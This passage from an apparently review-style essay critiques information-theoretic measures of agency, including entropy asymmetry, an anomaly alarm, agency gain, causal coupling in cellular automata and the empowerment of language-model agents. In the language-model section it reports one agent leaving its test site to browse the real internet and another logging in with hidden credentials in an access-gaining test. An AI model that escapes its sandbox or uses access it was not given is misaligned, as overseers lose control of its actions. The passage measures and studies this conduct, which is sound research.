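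Small samples may also distort the estimates. For HalfCheetah, the researchers divided each variable into three levels, combined the variables for each part of the body, and calculated entropies over windows of 300 steps. Six variables with three levels each have 729 possible combinations, more than twice the number of steps in a window. If no combination occurred twice, the fraction would be exactly 1/3 and the asymmetry would be 0, whatever the controller did. They measured an asymmetry of −0.56, so small samples can't be the whole explanation. A shuffled baseline would show how much they matter, but neither paper reports one. *The Informational Cost of Agency* leaves a systematic test of other numbers of levels and window lengths for later.

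The researchers also propose using these measures as an alarm. In their test, the alarm went off if any of four measures moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average in any later window. They disturbed each of the 21 controllers in eight ways, for example by increasing gravity or adding noise to the sensors. The alarm detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for an alarm based on the controller's reward.

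Under that rule, chance alone could set off the alarm in any of the roughly 119 non-overlapping windows after the disturbance in each run. If a measure followed a bell curve and nothing was wrong, it would still set off the alarm in about 27% of runs, and at least one of four unrelated measures would do so in about 72%. The four measures are related, so the true rate of false alarms is probably between those two figures. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test for false alarms on separate undisturbed data.

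They also applied the measure to 4,574 turns of conversation between a small language model and three larger ones, and found an average of 0.275, calculated from counts of word fragments. The measure was related to how similar the messages were in 29 of 34 test conditions, but to another model's ratings of their quality in only 15. So it seems to track repetition more than whether the conversation makes sense.

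### Affecting the world without encoding it

An action can have an effect before the system represents that it is acting. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied this in a small neural network with a continuously updated internal state of 192 numbers. The network predicts a signal with four channels, and its actions change one of them. Ye compares two predictors that both receive the internal state, only one of which also receives the action:

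agency gain = squared error without the action − squared error with it

This resembles control information, but it is conditioned on the internal state instead of the external one. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single channel's information in bits is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two errors. An 81% reduction in error would then correspond to about 1.2 bits.

Ye compared a network whose actions came from its own internal state with one whose actions were noise with the same mean, variance and persistence. When Ye disconnected the actions, the first network recovered to 74.8% of its earlier prediction accuracy and the second to 57.2%. Ye takes this as evidence that the first network had learned something about its own effect on the signal.

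Yet the network's internal state barely showed that it had recently acted. Ye trained it to distinguish acting now, having acted in the last 50 steps, and having been inactive for longer. A readout of the internal state identified only 12.3% of the moments in the middle category. When Ye gave the network a running average of the size of its recent actions as an extra input, the figure rose to 56.5%. That input almost gives the answer, which makes the increase less surprising. The percentages also leave out false positives, so a readout that always answered "recently" would score 100%.

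The evidence about memory is stronger. In a separate test, Ye trained both kinds of network to encode whether they were acting, reaching accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%. After the training signal ended, the network with real control stayed at 94.9%, while the one with noise fell to 53.9%, close to chance. The information seems to last when the network needs it to predict the results of its own actions.

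However, agency gain can't distinguish an agent from noise. Knowing the action reduced the prediction error by 98.8% when the actions were random and by 80.7% when the network chose them. Ye therefore adds a test that hides the action from the predictor. Hiding it multiplied the error by 17.3 for the network's chosen actions and by 0.95 after the random phase. But Ye explains that the untrained network was producing almost no action when the test was run after the random phase, so there was little to hide. The test also changes only the predictor's input and leaves the signal alone, so it shows what the predictor relies on.

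When Ye trained the network to increase its agency gain directly, its action became nearly constant and the gain disappeared. A nearly constant action would also leave little control information. Ye repeated this comparison from five random starting points, but most of the other results come from a single run of one very small system.

### Disturbing both sides of the boundary

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, avoid part of the estimation problem by intervening in a simulation. They use a ring of 210 on-or-off cells, with ten cells inside the boundary and the rest outside. The two regions can follow different update rules. The researchers make three measurements over 32 steps:

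1. They flip one inside cell and record which outside cells change.
2. They flip one outside cell near the boundary and record which inside cells change.
3. They flip one inside cell again but force the outside to follow its original course, to see whether the change persists inside.

The rules are deterministic, so the computer can run each starting arrangement with and without the flip and compare the results exactly. The only sampling error comes from the choice of starting arrangements. The first measurement is a version of through-information in which an experimenter sets the memory, but it is taken for one cell at a time.

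Many systems with no task pass the test. LuValle and colleagues combine the three measurements into a coupling score, which was above zero for 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs of rules they tested. When both regions followed rule 90, a simple rule, the score was 0.123, compared with a median of 0.004 for the 2,000 pairs. The location of the boundary also matters. For another pair of rules, influence was mostly inward with six cells inside the boundary but mostly outward with twenty, although this change also altered how many cells followed each rule.

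Their main result is a theorem about a simple task. A fair coin toss W sets a challenge, a sensor stores it in a memory M, the memory determines an action A, and the action produces a response R. The system succeeds if R matches W. If it fails with probability ε, which is less than one half, then I(W;M), I(M;A) and I(A;R) must each be at least 1 − h(ε) bits. The proof takes two steps:

1. Someone who sees the response can guess the challenge with error ε, so the response carries at least 1 − h(ε) bits about the challenge.
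2. This information had to pass through the memory and the action. By the data-processing inequality, each link must carry at least as much.

For this task, I(M;A) is predictive information and I(A;R) is control information. The theorem therefore supports treating the two scores as necessary for success, although it also requires information from the sensor. It assumes that the challenge is unpredictable, that no single response always works, and that the challenge can affect the response only through this chain. The camera stabiliser breaks the last assumption because the jerk also affects the picture directly, so it can succeed with a control information of 0.

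LuValle and colleagues also show that the scores aren't sufficient. They simulated two controllers with error rates of 10% in the sensor, 5% in the memory and 10% in the actuator. One was designed to match the challenge, and the other to do the opposite. Both had 0.714 bits from memory to action and 0.531 bits from action to response, but the first succeeded 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. A third controller that acted at random had 0 bits from memory to action and succeeded about half the time. The simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic, since the success rates follow from the error rates.

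### Language-model agents

Researchers have also measured the influence of agents whose internal states are too complicated to list. Song and colleagues estimated the effective empowerment of language models that play text games, browse websites and use software tools.

They first tested their method on two games where they could calculate the right answer. In one, the model moves around a grid that contains boxes, and in the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves discs between three rods. Their estimates put the states of each game in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they described the same state in different words, direct counting treated each wording as a separate state, and its typical error was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi. The neural estimates had errors of 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

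When the models were not asked to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Agents with higher effective empowerment tended to do better at the games.

The results outside games were less consistent. WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, and τ-bench simulates customer service.

| Environment | Relation between effective empowerment and task reward |
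|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | None |
| WebArena: all four combined | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Both rose with model size |
| τ-bench: retail | Smaller models had more empowerment but less reward |
| τ-bench: both combined | Rank correlation of 0.71 |

The combined τ-bench figure comes from three models in two settings. With only six points, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are much weaker than those available in late 2026.

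The retail test and the Reddit task were exceptions. In the retail test, the models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller ones used tool commands that didn't exist, and the varied error messages they got back counted as influence. On the Reddit task, one model left the test site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, where it had plenty of influence, but only over things unrelated to the task.

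Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access to more of a system. They hid a username and password on a shop's website, and the strongest agent logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones −0.094. The difference was statistically significant, but the negative average means that the estimation error was at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the score for valid details.

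Another problem would remain even with perfect estimates. Each agent's task influences both its current and later actions, but the calculation leaves the task out. Suppose only agents tasked with finding printers click on a certain dead link. The click does nothing, but it reveals the task, so it helps predict which pages the agent will visit later. Part of the measured influence could therefore come from the task, as a common cause, rather than from the actions themselves. Setting some of the agent's actions at random would rule this out.

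These measurements cover only the outside half of the test. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines the internal states of a language model moving around a text-based grid and finds that they can contain the information needed for a good move even when the model makes a bad one. Finding knowledge about the world inside a model therefore does not establish that that knowledge guides the model's actions, which is the question predictive information addresses.

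Later work has applied empowerment to other kinds of agents. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates it from logs of past behaviour. Three of the four methods it uses for comparison estimate how much the action taken reveals about a later state, as Song and colleagues do. Its own method measures how much a skill reveals about a later state.

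Ji and colleagues trained agents to look for situations in which they can use many different skills. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. The researchers counted only an agent's influence over its inventory. If they had included its health, an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to injure itself.

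### Stones, noise and agents together

None of these studies measures both scores on stones, noise sources and agents together, and perhaps no published experiment does. Ye compares an acting network with matched noise but doesn't calculate the two scores. LuValle and colleagues include a random controller but no stone, and Tsiokos measures empowerment and persistence in a simulated ring.

The missing experiment could place a stone, a heater that switches at random, a thermostat, a toy drummer, and programs trained to keep the room comfortable in a simulated room. One noise source should switch on and off with the same frequency and persistence as a trained program, as in Ye's study, so that the switching pattern alone couldn't distinguish them. The researchers would fix the boundaries, lags and thresholds in advance, and the person calculating the scores wouldn't know which object was which.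 They would start each object many times from random states, collect enough data to make the false information negligible, and compare every score with a suitable shuffled baseline. They would calculate the scores first from recordings alone, then after setting the actions at random, and finally after setting the internal states at random. The stone and the random heater should fail, and the trained programs should pass, at least when the experimenter sets their actions. The toy drummer should also pass, so the experiment would show how often the test accepts things that aren't agents.
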